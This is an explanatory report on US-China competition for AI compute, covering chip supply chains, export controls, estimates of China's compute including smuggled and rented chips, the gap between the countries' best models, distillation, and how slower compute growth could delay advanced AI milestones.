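# US-China competition for AI compute: its effect on when AGI arrives and on the pressure to race

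## What is AI compute, and why do the US and China compete for it?

Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train, test and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It consists of specialized chips, the data centers that hold them and the electricity to run them. The United States and China lead the world in AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026) reports that of 164 frontier models (models near the state of the art) released in 2025, 79 came from Chinese organizations and 68 from American ones. The two countries are much less evenly matched in compute. American companies design the best AI chips, and a Taiwanese company makes nearly all of them. Since 2022, the US government has restricted which of these chips Chinese buyers can get.

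People in both countries think compute matters a great deal. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, has called it "arguably the single biggest driver of AI progress" (Ostrovsky, 2026, *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI*). Liang Wenfeng, the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the bans on shipments of advanced chips.

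### Uses and units

The best-known use of compute is training, in which a developer runs enormous amounts of data through a neural network and adjusts the network until it performs well. Running the finished model for users is called inference. A single answer takes very little compute, but OpenAI has around a billion users. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference and half to research and development.

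Training the models that actually come out takes up surprisingly little of the research half. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, and only a tenth of that on the final training runs of the models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificially generated training data and other research. At two much smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, final runs took about 12 and 23 percent. (These are shares of spending. Experiments leave chips idle more often, so the final runs' share of the actual calculations is probably higher.)

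In the US-China rivalry, a tenfold gap in compute therefore need not produce a tenfold gap in anything else. A company can skip many experiments if a competitor's results show which ideas work. It is unclear how much followers save this way. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

AI chips differ so much in computing power that simply counting them is of little use. Their capacity is therefore usually measured in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database calculates the H100e of a group of identical chips by dividing one chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. 8-bit numbers are low-precision, but they suffice for much AI work.

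Epoch AI puts the peak speed of Huawei's Ascend 910C, a leading Chinese AI chip, at 1,500 to 1,600 trillion operations per second, compared with roughly 1,980 trillion for the H100. Dividing the midpoint, 1,550, by 1,980 gives 0.78, so one 910C counts as 0.78 H100e. Huawei produced about 600,000 910Cs in 2025, or about 470,000 H100e. Epoch's simulation, which allows for uncertainty in both inputs, gives 460,000. By the same method, Google's TPUv7 counts as 2.3 H100e.

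H100e is based on a chip's specified peak speed, so totals in H100e can overstate the capacity of a fleet with weak memory or networking. Nvidia built the H800, a variant of the H100, for the Chinese market before Washington banned it in 2023. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower links to other chips. It counts as one full H100e, although a large training run would get less out of it.

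The total also depends on which chips are counted. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a rough range of 12 to 16 million for those in working use, because installation takes time. The chips in working use are called the installed base, which can be several times the number delivered in a year if sales are growing slowly, or only slightly larger if they are growing fast. A count by owner also differs from a count by user, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent most of what they use from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A company can also rent chips in another country (remote access), so a count of the chips in China would miss some of what Chinese developers use.

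### From design to data center

The B300, Nvidia's main AI chip at the end of 2025, is a good example because hardly any country could make it alone.

Nvidia designs the chip in the United States but has no factory to make it. It sends the design to a chip factory, or fab, which uses light to print it in layers onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. This process is called lithography, and the finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells machines that can print with it, and developing them took decades and billions of dollars. A fab can make fairly advanced chips without these machines, but with a significant loss of efficiency.

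The fab in question belongs to TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC controls about 90 percent of the world's most advanced fabrication. It does have rivals. Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States both brought chips of the newest generation, "2-nanometer", to market in early 2026, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026), before TSMC did. (The nanometer figures are now labels for successive generations and no longer measure anything on the chip.)

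So far this has not reduced TSMC's dominance. Its share of the whole contract chipmaking market, including older generations of chips, rose from 71 percent in mid-2025 to 75 percent in the third quarter of 2026, while Samsung's fell from 8 percent to 6 percent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Pure-Foundry Market Share*. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* plausibly argues that few customers want to switch because getting a design working in another company's fab takes years and the new supplier may turn out to be worse. Adding capacity is also slow, since a fab takes two to three years to build.

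The processor TSMC makes can process data far faster than ordinary memory can supply it, so it needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make essentially all of it. Each B300 has 288 gigabytes, and by the end of 2025 memory made up about two-thirds of the component cost of American AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026).

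The next step is advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into a finished AI chip. TSMC sets them side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, which allows far denser connections than a circuit board would. In late 2024 and early 2025, packaging limited the world's output of AI chips. Memory became the bottleneck during 2025, and Epoch expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. TSMC has fabs in Arizona, but as of early 2026 the chips made there still had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging.

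The chip ships about sixteen weeks after its processor is fabricated. Most B300s are installed in racks of 72, in data centers that need a lot of power. Electricity is the only major input for which the United States is in a weak position. According to Akimitsu, a typical new US power plant waits about five years for a grid connection. China has produced more energy than the United States since 2010.

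Most of the shares below are Akimitsu's, as of July 2026. The one for fabrication is Epoch AI's.

| Step | Main companies | Where they are based | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | United States | 86% (Nvidia) |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | Netherlands | 100% |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States | about 90% (TSMC) |
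| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | about 57% (largest of the three) |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | 90% |
| Cloud data centers | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | United States | 63% (the three together) |

The table omits China, though Chinese companies work at several of these steps. Huawei and Cambricon design AI chips, and SMIC, the country's leading contract chipmaker, fabricates them. SMIC makes Cambricon's main chip with a process roughly equivalent to TSMC's 7-nanometer generation, and the chip counts as only about a quarter of an H100. Huawei's chips are faster, but Huawei bought processors from TSMC and imported high-bandwidth memory until the US government tightened its rules. This may explain why estimates of Huawei's output differ widely. The US Commerce Department put it at just 200,000 AI chips for 2025, and Epoch AI suggests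 that this figure may cover only chips that Huawei made entirely within China.

China's own strength is earlier in the supply chain, in raw materials. It produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal that chipmakers need, and processes about 90 percent of rare earths. In 2023 it began to require licenses for gallium exports, and in 2024 it banned gallium exports to the United States. Akimitsu points out that gallium is not scarce. It is a trace by-product of aluminum ores, and China dominates the supply because it built the refining capacity. Other countries could build their own, which seems much easier than creating a rival to ASML.

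### Why governments want to control it

AI also depends on data, algorithms (the methods for turning data and compute into a working model) and skilled people, but governments have targeted chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of why.

Governments can control chips more easily than algorithms, mostly because chips are physical objects. Once someone publishes an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and no government can take it back. The US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, in the 1970s and failed. A chip can do only one customer's work at a time, and whoever holds it can shut everyone else out by unplugging it. Chips are also easy to count and their speeds are on record, so officials can write rules with numerical limits. Large clusters of chips are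 hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling and networking, about as much as tens of thousands of American homes.

The narrow supply chain adds to the competition because a government that wants to cut off a rival needs the cooperation of only a handful of companies. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes this narrowness as an asset that governments should preserve, since new chips are easier to track when they come from few places. But it is an asset only to those who control the narrow points. Akimitsu observes that the danger is losing an input such as gallium or packaging altogether, since it makes up so little of a product's cost that a price rise would hardly matter. The United States can exploit a chokepoint but is also vulnerable to one, because it depends on Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands for steps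 it cannot yet replace.

The main instrument here is the export control, a government rule that restricts the sale of chips, chipmaking machines or computing services to another country. The American rules define the restricted AI chips by their performance, and they also cover ASML's lithography systems. Export controls work best before a sale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the controls themselves give officials no way to check who is using a chip years later, notice that a buyer has passed it on through a third country, or stop a restricted company from renting the same capacity in the cloud. Chips are easier to withhold than ideas, as Sastry and colleagues argue, but that advantage shrinks once the chips have been sold.

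### What the race is about

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 declares, "The AI race is America's to win" (copy hosted by the think tank CNAS, 2025). It also calls denying advanced compute to adversaries a matter of "both geostrategic competition and national security", in a passage quoted by the law and policy journal Just Security. The policy researcher Lennart Heim told Ostrovsky that people have several finish lines in mind for the race: spreading AI through the economy, building robots, or creating artificial general intelligence.

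Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people do. This definition is loose, and people make it precise in different ways, so two forecasters who give different dates for AGI may be predicting different events.

A country's lead is how many months ago it was at its follower's current level. If the best Chinese model today matches the best American model of seven months ago, the American lead is seven months, which is the average Ostrovsky reported in January 2026 from Epoch AI's data. The catch-up time is how long China would need to draw level if American developers stopped work. It could be shorter than the lead, because a follower can copy, or longer, because a follower with fewer chips may progress more slowly.

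Racing dynamics occur when each rival speeds up and takes less care because it expects the other to do the same. Racing differs from ordinary competition in the reason for the hurry. A company that drops a month of safety testing because it fears a rival will launch first is racing, while one that buys more chips to meet customer demand is only competing. The difference is hard to see from outside, since both companies would be building as fast as they can and might well talk about winning.

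The rivalry raises three separate questions. The first is whether competition for compute makes AGI arrive sooner than it otherwise would. The second is under what conditions it pushes both countries to take less care, and whether the country in front has enough of a lead to slow down. The third is how an invasion of Taiwan would affect the supply of compute and each side's position, since almost every advanced AI chip depends on factories on the island, which China claims as its own.

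## How far ahead is the US, in compute and in AI models?

In late 2026 the United States had about seven times as much AI compute as China, and its best models were six to nine months ahead. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution gave both figures in November in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. They are reasonable middle estimates, but published figures for China's share of the world's compute range from 5 to 14 percent, mostly because people count different chips.

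### Three ways to count

Epoch AI counted the chips located in each country, using customs records and figures on domestic production. Its *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of findings, reports that 72 percent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself, a ratio of about seven to one.

China's share looks smaller when compute is counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and that five American companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle) owned more than 70 percent. Google alone owned about a quarter. This count leaves out smuggled chips, chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and chips from Chinese designers other than Huawei.

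The most useful measure of what Chinese developers can build is the number of chips they can use, wherever the chips are and whoever owns them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in spring 2026, put this at 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The central estimate is about 14 percent of the 20 million that manufacturers had sold worldwide. A colleague's independent estimate, based on the compute China's models would need for training and serving, was nearly the same. Even so, ChinaTalk is confident of its figure only to within an order of magnitude.

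The three counts roughly agree once smuggled chips and chips rented abroad are taken into account. Just over 5 percent of 20 million H100e is a little more than 1 million. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 for smuggled chips gives about 1.7 million, or 9 percent, which is close to the share that the customs records show. Adding another million for chips rented abroad gives roughly ChinaTalk's total.

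Most of these figures describe the end of 2025, and both countries have far more compute now. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. The share of compute that China owns has been falling.

### Where Chinese companies get their compute

ChinaTalk divides its total among four sources.

| Source | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Share of total |
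|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |

Legal imports are the best-documented part because the sellers are public companies. Nvidia kept designing weaker chips to comply with each new US rule, and the US kept banning them. Nvidia sold about 1.5 million of the last of these, the H20, before the US restricted it in April 2025. They equal only 224,000 H100e because the H20 calculates slowly. But the H20 has fast memory, and according to ChinaTalk it is arguably better than the H100 at inference (serving a finished model to users). So China's legal imports are probably more useful than the table suggests, at least for inference.

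Smuggling is much harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated it in two ways, the first of which started from exports. Epoch added up the chips in indictments and press investigations and got nearly 300,000 H100e. Two cases account for most of this total. US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, reportedly has tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centers than it imported. Epoch then discounted for false or exaggerated allegations and assumed that investigators catch about a quarter of all smuggling, a rate based partly on tax evasion. The resulting median estimate was 530,000 H100e.

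On the Chinese side, Epoch multiplied the number of gray-market sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, and got 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows the detection rate, and Epoch considers anything from 10 to 80 percent plausible.

A newer estimate is higher. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, December 4, 2026) reports data from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis showing that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power ended up in China. OpenAI's data centers had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100e. With a similar mix of chips, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 1.3 million H100e. That is twice Epoch's median estimate for smuggling but within its range, and it includes chips that arrived in 2026.

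SemiAnalysis draws partly on private sources, so outsiders can't fully check the total. Its public evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China. Legal trade could explain part of this gap, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it went next. Every server that passes through Malaysia therefore adds to the gap, including ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. The prices are stronger evidence, because servers that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, far too much for ordinary machines. SemiAnalysis puts this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. Epoch AI separately found a pattern consistent with about $3 billion of smuggling through Malaysia in 2024 and 2025 together. If both are right, smuggling grew a lot in 2026.

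The largest source in ChinaTalk's table, remote access, was mostly legal. American export rules covered the movement of physical goods, so a Chinese company could generally send computing jobs to Malaysia over the internet. Exceptions included companies that were already on a US blacklist or hid behind a shell company, according to 华尔街见闻's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an August 2026 article on the risks of using computing power in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk estimated the volume of remote access from known projects, such as a large cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, and added an allowance for unknown ones.

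Chinese companies can probably use chips abroad for large training runs, though ChinaTalk doubts it because of the delay in sending data over long distances. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with other chips in the same building, so the link to China hardly matters. Data center staff told the Chinese magazine Caijing that many companies train abroad, where the best chips are, and serve users from data centers at home, which is the reverse of what ChinaTalk expects.

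The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2026 that Chinese companies rented "as much as a quarter" of their computing power (quoted in Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI*, 2026), while ChinaTalk's figures imply more than a third. Both estimates could be right if they describe different dates. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts remote access at about 1 million H100e for 2026, almost the same as ChinaTalk's earlier figure. Chinese companies kept acquiring other chips between the two estimates, which would have brought the rented share down to about a quarter. A US rule announced in mid-November is meant to close off this rented access.

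### What Huawei can make

If Washington blocks both smuggling and rental, China will depend mainly on its own chips. Huawei supplies more than three-quarters of the compute from Chinese chips. Epoch AI expects it to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia, but Huawei's chips are much weaker. Measured in H100 equivalents, Huawei's output comes to 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia.

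Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. The older Ascend 910C performs about three-quarters as many. The decline is probably because many 910C processors came from TSMC, while the 950 relies much more on SMIC, whose manufacturing produces more defects. A defect ruins a whole processor, so Huawei made the processors smaller and lost fewer of them.

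Memory supply limits how many chips Huawei can make more than processor supply does. Half of Huawei's 2026 output uses a slower kind of memory because the company can't get enough of the high-bandwidth kind. Another 430,000 chips depend on a stockpile of Korean memory and on memory smuggled in 2025. Epoch expects Huawei to use up the stockpile this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China makes in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

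Comparing chips by raw speed slightly understates how good Huawei's are. How fast a model can write an answer, one word at a time, depends heavily on how fast the chip can read its memory. The version of the 950 with high-bandwidth memory may match Nvidia's B300 in memory speed per dollar, if it costs around $20,000, as Epoch assumes. Huawei also connects 384 chips into one fast system, compared with 72 for Nvidia. But Huawei's software is less mature, so its chips probably spend more time idle.

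In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Ascend 950s already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, TechNode reported. The 950 is best suited to this kind of work, running a trained model for users. It is less certain how useful Chinese chips are for training. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, has said that it trained a model with a trillion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats as open questions whether this is plausible and how close China is to training frontier models entirely on its own hardware.

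Outsiders can also study Huawei's data centers using satellite images, as Cottier and Bye (2026) did for a campus in Inner Mongolia in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They identified the cooling units on and around the buildings and estimated how much heat the units could remove. This gives the power available for computers, since nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Moving fans and a plume of water vapor suggested that three were running. Cottier and Bye then used Huawei's sales over time to infer that the chips inside were probably about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs.

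The Chinese site's estimated capacity is 81,000 H100e (range 36,000 to 141,000). Only two other Chinese sites in the search seemed likely to match or slightly exceed it. The world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. This compares single sites, not national totals, and a country with many medium-sized data centers could have more compute than its largest one suggests. But developers prefer to train large models in one place, and China seems to have no comparable site within its borders.

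Electricity is China's clearest advantage. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes a vast buildout of power plants that could help China narrow the gap in AI. China needs the extra power because its chips are less efficient. Assuming Horinger's capacity is spread evenly over its buildings, it gets about 380 H100e per megawatt, compared with about 900 for OpenAI's data centers at the end of 2025. Cheap, plentiful electricity lets China run inefficient chips, but it can't make up for the country's current chip shortage. More power plants would help more in a few years, if China's chip output grows.

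### The gap between the best models

The US lead in models is much smaller than its lead in compute. Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 found that China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up*. This finding is based on scores from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was 39 points, or 2.7 percent, ahead of the best Chinese one, ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0, according to CryptoRank. In May 2023 the gap was more than 300 points.

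The percentage means very little, because adding a thousand points to every model's Arena score would change it without changing how often each model should win. As with chess ratings, the expected win rate depends only on the difference between scores. A model that leads by *d* points should win a fraction 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of its comparisons, which is 85 percent for a lead of 300 points and 56 percent for a lead of 39. So in less than three years, users went from strongly preferring the American model to barely preferring it.

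Estimates in months are less flattering to China.

| Date | Source | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Ostrovsky, from Epoch AI's data | 7 months on average |
| November 12, 2026 | Dan Wang | 6 to 9 months |
| November 27, 2026 | Tom's Hardware | may widen to as much as 9 months |
| November 29, 2026 | Michael Parekh | from 3–6 months to 9 |

The last two rows need some explanation. Ahmed (2026), writing in Tom's Hardware, blames export controls and a crackdown on distillation for the wider gap. Parekh (2026), in a technology newsletter, says that Chinese developers relied on smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American models, and that Washington and the American labs moved to block all three in November. Both wrote within two weeks of the new US rule, too soon to see its effect on a finished model. The nine-month figure is therefore a forecast, though a reasonable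 one.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) forecast that China would match American models in 2025, but China fell just short. In July 2026 the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models on several tests and beat some of them on others. Semafor's *China closes the gap in AI race with US* (2026) reports that a Bloomberg analysis in August found the top American systems still ahead, but by a shrinking margin. I therefore read the table as showing a lead of around half a year for most of 2026, with good reasons to expect it to grow.

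### Why a large gap in compute gives a small gap in models

The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. At that rate, the US's sevenfold lead in compute puts it only about 21 months ahead of China (log 7 / log 3 = 1.8 years). If compute were all that mattered, China's models would be nearly two years behind. They are six to nine months behind, so other factors must account for the difference of about a year.

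No lab uses a whole country's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped American labs together used less than half. Much of the rest is used to recommend videos, target advertisements or run smaller models. China's companies together had more compute than OpenAI did.

This doesn't explain much by itself, since China also divides its compute among many companies. It matters because final training runs use only a small share of a company's compute. OpenAI devotes half of its compute to research. If final training runs take a tenth of that half, they need only about 85,000 of its 1.7 million H100e, running all year, which is roughly the size of Horinger. The calculation is crude, because it combines shares from two different years and treats shares of spending as shares of chips. But it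 suggests that several Chinese companies could train a near-frontier model with the compute they have if they already knew what to train. They don't have enough for the other nine-tenths of the research compute, which goes to experiments that show which methods work.

Chinese labs can get many of those results by diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods to the follower. Some of it happens through publication, and Chinese labs are unusually open with each other. Most of them publish their models' code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission. Other developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. Luong argues that this openness lets Chinese labs work close to the frontier with little compute, which makes sense because when one lab finds a better design,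 the others needn't repeat the search. But American labs can read the same papers, so Chinese openness narrows the gap only to the extent that American labs keep their own methods secret, learn less from the Chinese work than Chinese labs do, or already know what it contains.

A follower can also reach last year's level with less compute than the leader used, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less. If the compute needed for a given level falls to a third each year, a lab seven months behind would need only about half as much as the leader did. Chinese companies also have more reason to look for ways to use less compute. Brookings describes China's industry as a whole as more focused on efficient models and on getting people to use AI than on a single race to AGI.

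#### Distillation

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is the most disputed form of diffusion. A language model gives every possible next word a probability. In the original form of distillation, training adjusts the weaker model, called the student, until its probabilities are close to those of the stronger model, called the teacher. When the teacher gives "Paris" 90 percent and "Lyon" 4 percent, the student learns more than it would from a text that contains only "Paris", because it also learns which wrong answers are nearly right.

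A company that can only use a rival's model over the internet usually can't see all these probabilities, so it works from text:

1. It writes a large number of questions and tasks, often in areas where its own model is weak, such as programming.
2. It sends them to the stronger model and saves the answers, including any visible reasoning.
3. It throws out the bad answers, for example by running the code to see if it works.
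4. It trains its own model to produce the answers that remain.

This saves compute because the student doesn't have to repeat the teacher's trial and error. A model that learns to program that way may make hundreds of failed attempts for each useful success, while the student trains only on the successes. But the student must already be fairly capable, or it will copy the style of the answers without the skill. It learns best what the questions covered, and copying alone gives it little chance of overtaking its teacher. The teacher's owner can also look for accounts that send suspicious numbers of questions and block them.

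It is unclear how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models. On July 22, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's top model on a large scale and of training Kimi K3 on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand. China's foreign ministry replied that the country's progress came from self-reliance and openness, and objected to politicizing technology. In a paper on how the competition might look in 2028, Anthropic urges the US government to disrupt distillation and tighten controls on compute. Anthropic knows more than most about who queries its models, but stricter rules would hurt its competitors, so its word alone is not enough to establish how much distillation matters. The next year may provide better evidence. If American labs block distillation and Chinese models still keep pace, distillation mattered less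 than the labs believed.

### What benchmarks miss

Benchmarks compare models that the public can use. A lab that keeps its best model to itself for several months is more advanced than benchmarks show, and it can use that model for its own research in the meantime. The same is true of Chinese labs, but those that release their weights to attract users have less reason to hold models back.

The size of the measured gap also depends on the test. Voters on Arena can hardly tell two models apart when both answer everyday questions well, even if one is much better at hard problems. Researcher Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that American models keep a clear lead on a wide range of benchmarks, including long tasks that models carry out on their own. Such tasks are probably closer to what matters for AGI. Distillation may widen the difference between test scores and real ability, since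 a model trained on another model's outputs can do well on the kinds of problem it has copied and worse on unfamiliar ones.

RAND makes the more basic objection that a benchmark measures how good one copy of a model is, not how many copies a country can run. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) reports that in November 2026 DeepSeek began cutting off long conversations and limiting daily use for free users, apparently to save computing power. Revenue shows a similar gap. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, though Chinese companies also charge much less.

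The number of copies of a model that a country can run matters more as AI does more of the work. A country with seven times the compute can, very roughly, run seven times as many copies of an equally efficient model to write software, answer customers or do AI research. Two countries whose best models score almost the same could therefore get very different amounts of work out of them.

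## How does the supply of compute affect when AGI arrives?

More compute brings AGI closer, but with diminishing returns. Modelers often assume that a lab needs four times the compute to do research twice as fast. A compute shortage would delay AGI much more if AGI is still far off. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that a plausible slowdown in compute growth would delay AI that can do month-long software tasks from 2029 to 2033, and would delay nearer milestones less. Progress has sped up since the paper was written, probably because AI now does much of AI research. It is unclear whether this automation makes compute more or less important.

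### Three uses for extra compute

A developer can put extra compute into larger training runs, more experiments, or more copies of the models it already has.

A larger training run usually produces a more capable model even if the developer changes nothing else. Whitfill and colleagues measured this effect in Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two model families that each come in several sizes trained by nearly the same methods. They measured capability by time horizon, a metric the research group METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. Time horizon rose roughly as training compute to the power 0.45, so ten times the compute made it about 2.8 times as long. This relationship held fairly well as compute grew about 10,000-fold,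 but the gains leveled off slightly at the top, and the study covered only two model families.

Experiments lead to better algorithms. Researchers try most new ideas on small models and scale up the ones that work, and each improvement makes every later training run more effective. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms make training compute about 3.5 times as effective each year, but the 95 percent interval runs from about 2 to 37, so the estimate is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

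Extra copies of a finished model can work as researchers and engineers. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) doing this at any one time, according to the Reuters story *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. Copies that serve customers help indirectly, because their revenue pays for chips. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026.

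All three uses draw on the same chips. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page reported that demand for tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. A lab that serves more customers can buy more chips next year, but it has fewer left for research now.

### Why four times the compute only doubles the speed

The usual way to model research speed is

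research speed = *k* × compute^*p*,

where *k* is a constant and *p* is less than 1. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause in AI development, sets *p* at one half. Research speed is then proportional to the square root of compute. A lab with four times the compute does research twice as fast, and it needs sixteen times the compute to go four times as fast. If it lost half its chips, it would slow down by only 29 percent. The sevenfold American lead in compute would make American research about 2.6 times as fast as Chinese research, if both countries used their chips equally well and learned nothing from each other.

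The power is probably below one. Researchers can't use the results of one experiment to design another that runs at the same time. They also test their most promising ideas first, so extra chips go to less promising ones. But Gan assumes a power of one half for convenience and does not estimate it from data.

Whitfill and colleagues add that ideas get harder to find. In their model, a lab whose compute stayed constant would keep improving its algorithms, but ever more slowly. To keep up a steady rate of improvement, it has to keep adding compute. The argument has three steps:

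1. A model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.
2. After a transition of some months, the growth rate of that efficiency is proportional to the growth rate of the compute spent on experiments.
3. If a lab splits its research compute between training and experiments in fixed proportions, both parts of effective compute grow in proportion to total research compute.

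The growth rate of the time horizon is therefore proportional to the growth rate of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too. This result assumes the relation in the first step is a power law, which the Llama and Qwen data support but don't prove.

### What slower growth would do

Compute at the leading labs has grown so fast that some slowdown seems likely. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's total tripled each year. A lab can grow faster than the total only until it uses most of the world's compute. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 percent of the world's compute, grow a third faster than the total, and use about 80 percent within five years. For the labs to keep growing fourfold a year after that, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, from perhaps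 $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch doesn't expect progress to stop suddenly, because the stock of chips can keep growing for years even if spending is flat.

Whitfill and colleagues modeled a slowdown of this kind. They used OpenAI's projections of its spending on compute, which follow the past trend until about 2028 and then flatten, and assumed that chips would keep getting cheaper at the same rate. They compared the result with a scenario in which compute keeps growing at its 2018–2025 rate.

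| Software tasks that AI can do | Share of attempts that succeed | Delay from the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| One-week tasks | 50% | 2 years |
| One-month tasks | 50% | 4 years (2029 to 2033) |
| One-month tasks | 80% | 7 years |

A slowdown in compute growth delays harder milestones more, because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins. If compute growth halved today, a capability one year away would take two years to reach, and one four years away would take eight.

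A one-time loss of chips delays AGI much less than slower growth in compute does. If a lab that doubles its compute every six months loses half of it, the lab recovers in six months, and it still has its algorithms. METR's 2025 paper similarly notes that forecasts in general depend much more on the doubling time than on the starting level. Losing Taiwanese chips would therefore matter mostly because it would slow growth, since the chips already installed elsewhere would keep running.

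The delays could be longer than the table shows. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed for the leveling-off in their data, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven. Leaving out human researchers matters less. With them included, halving compute growth cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50.

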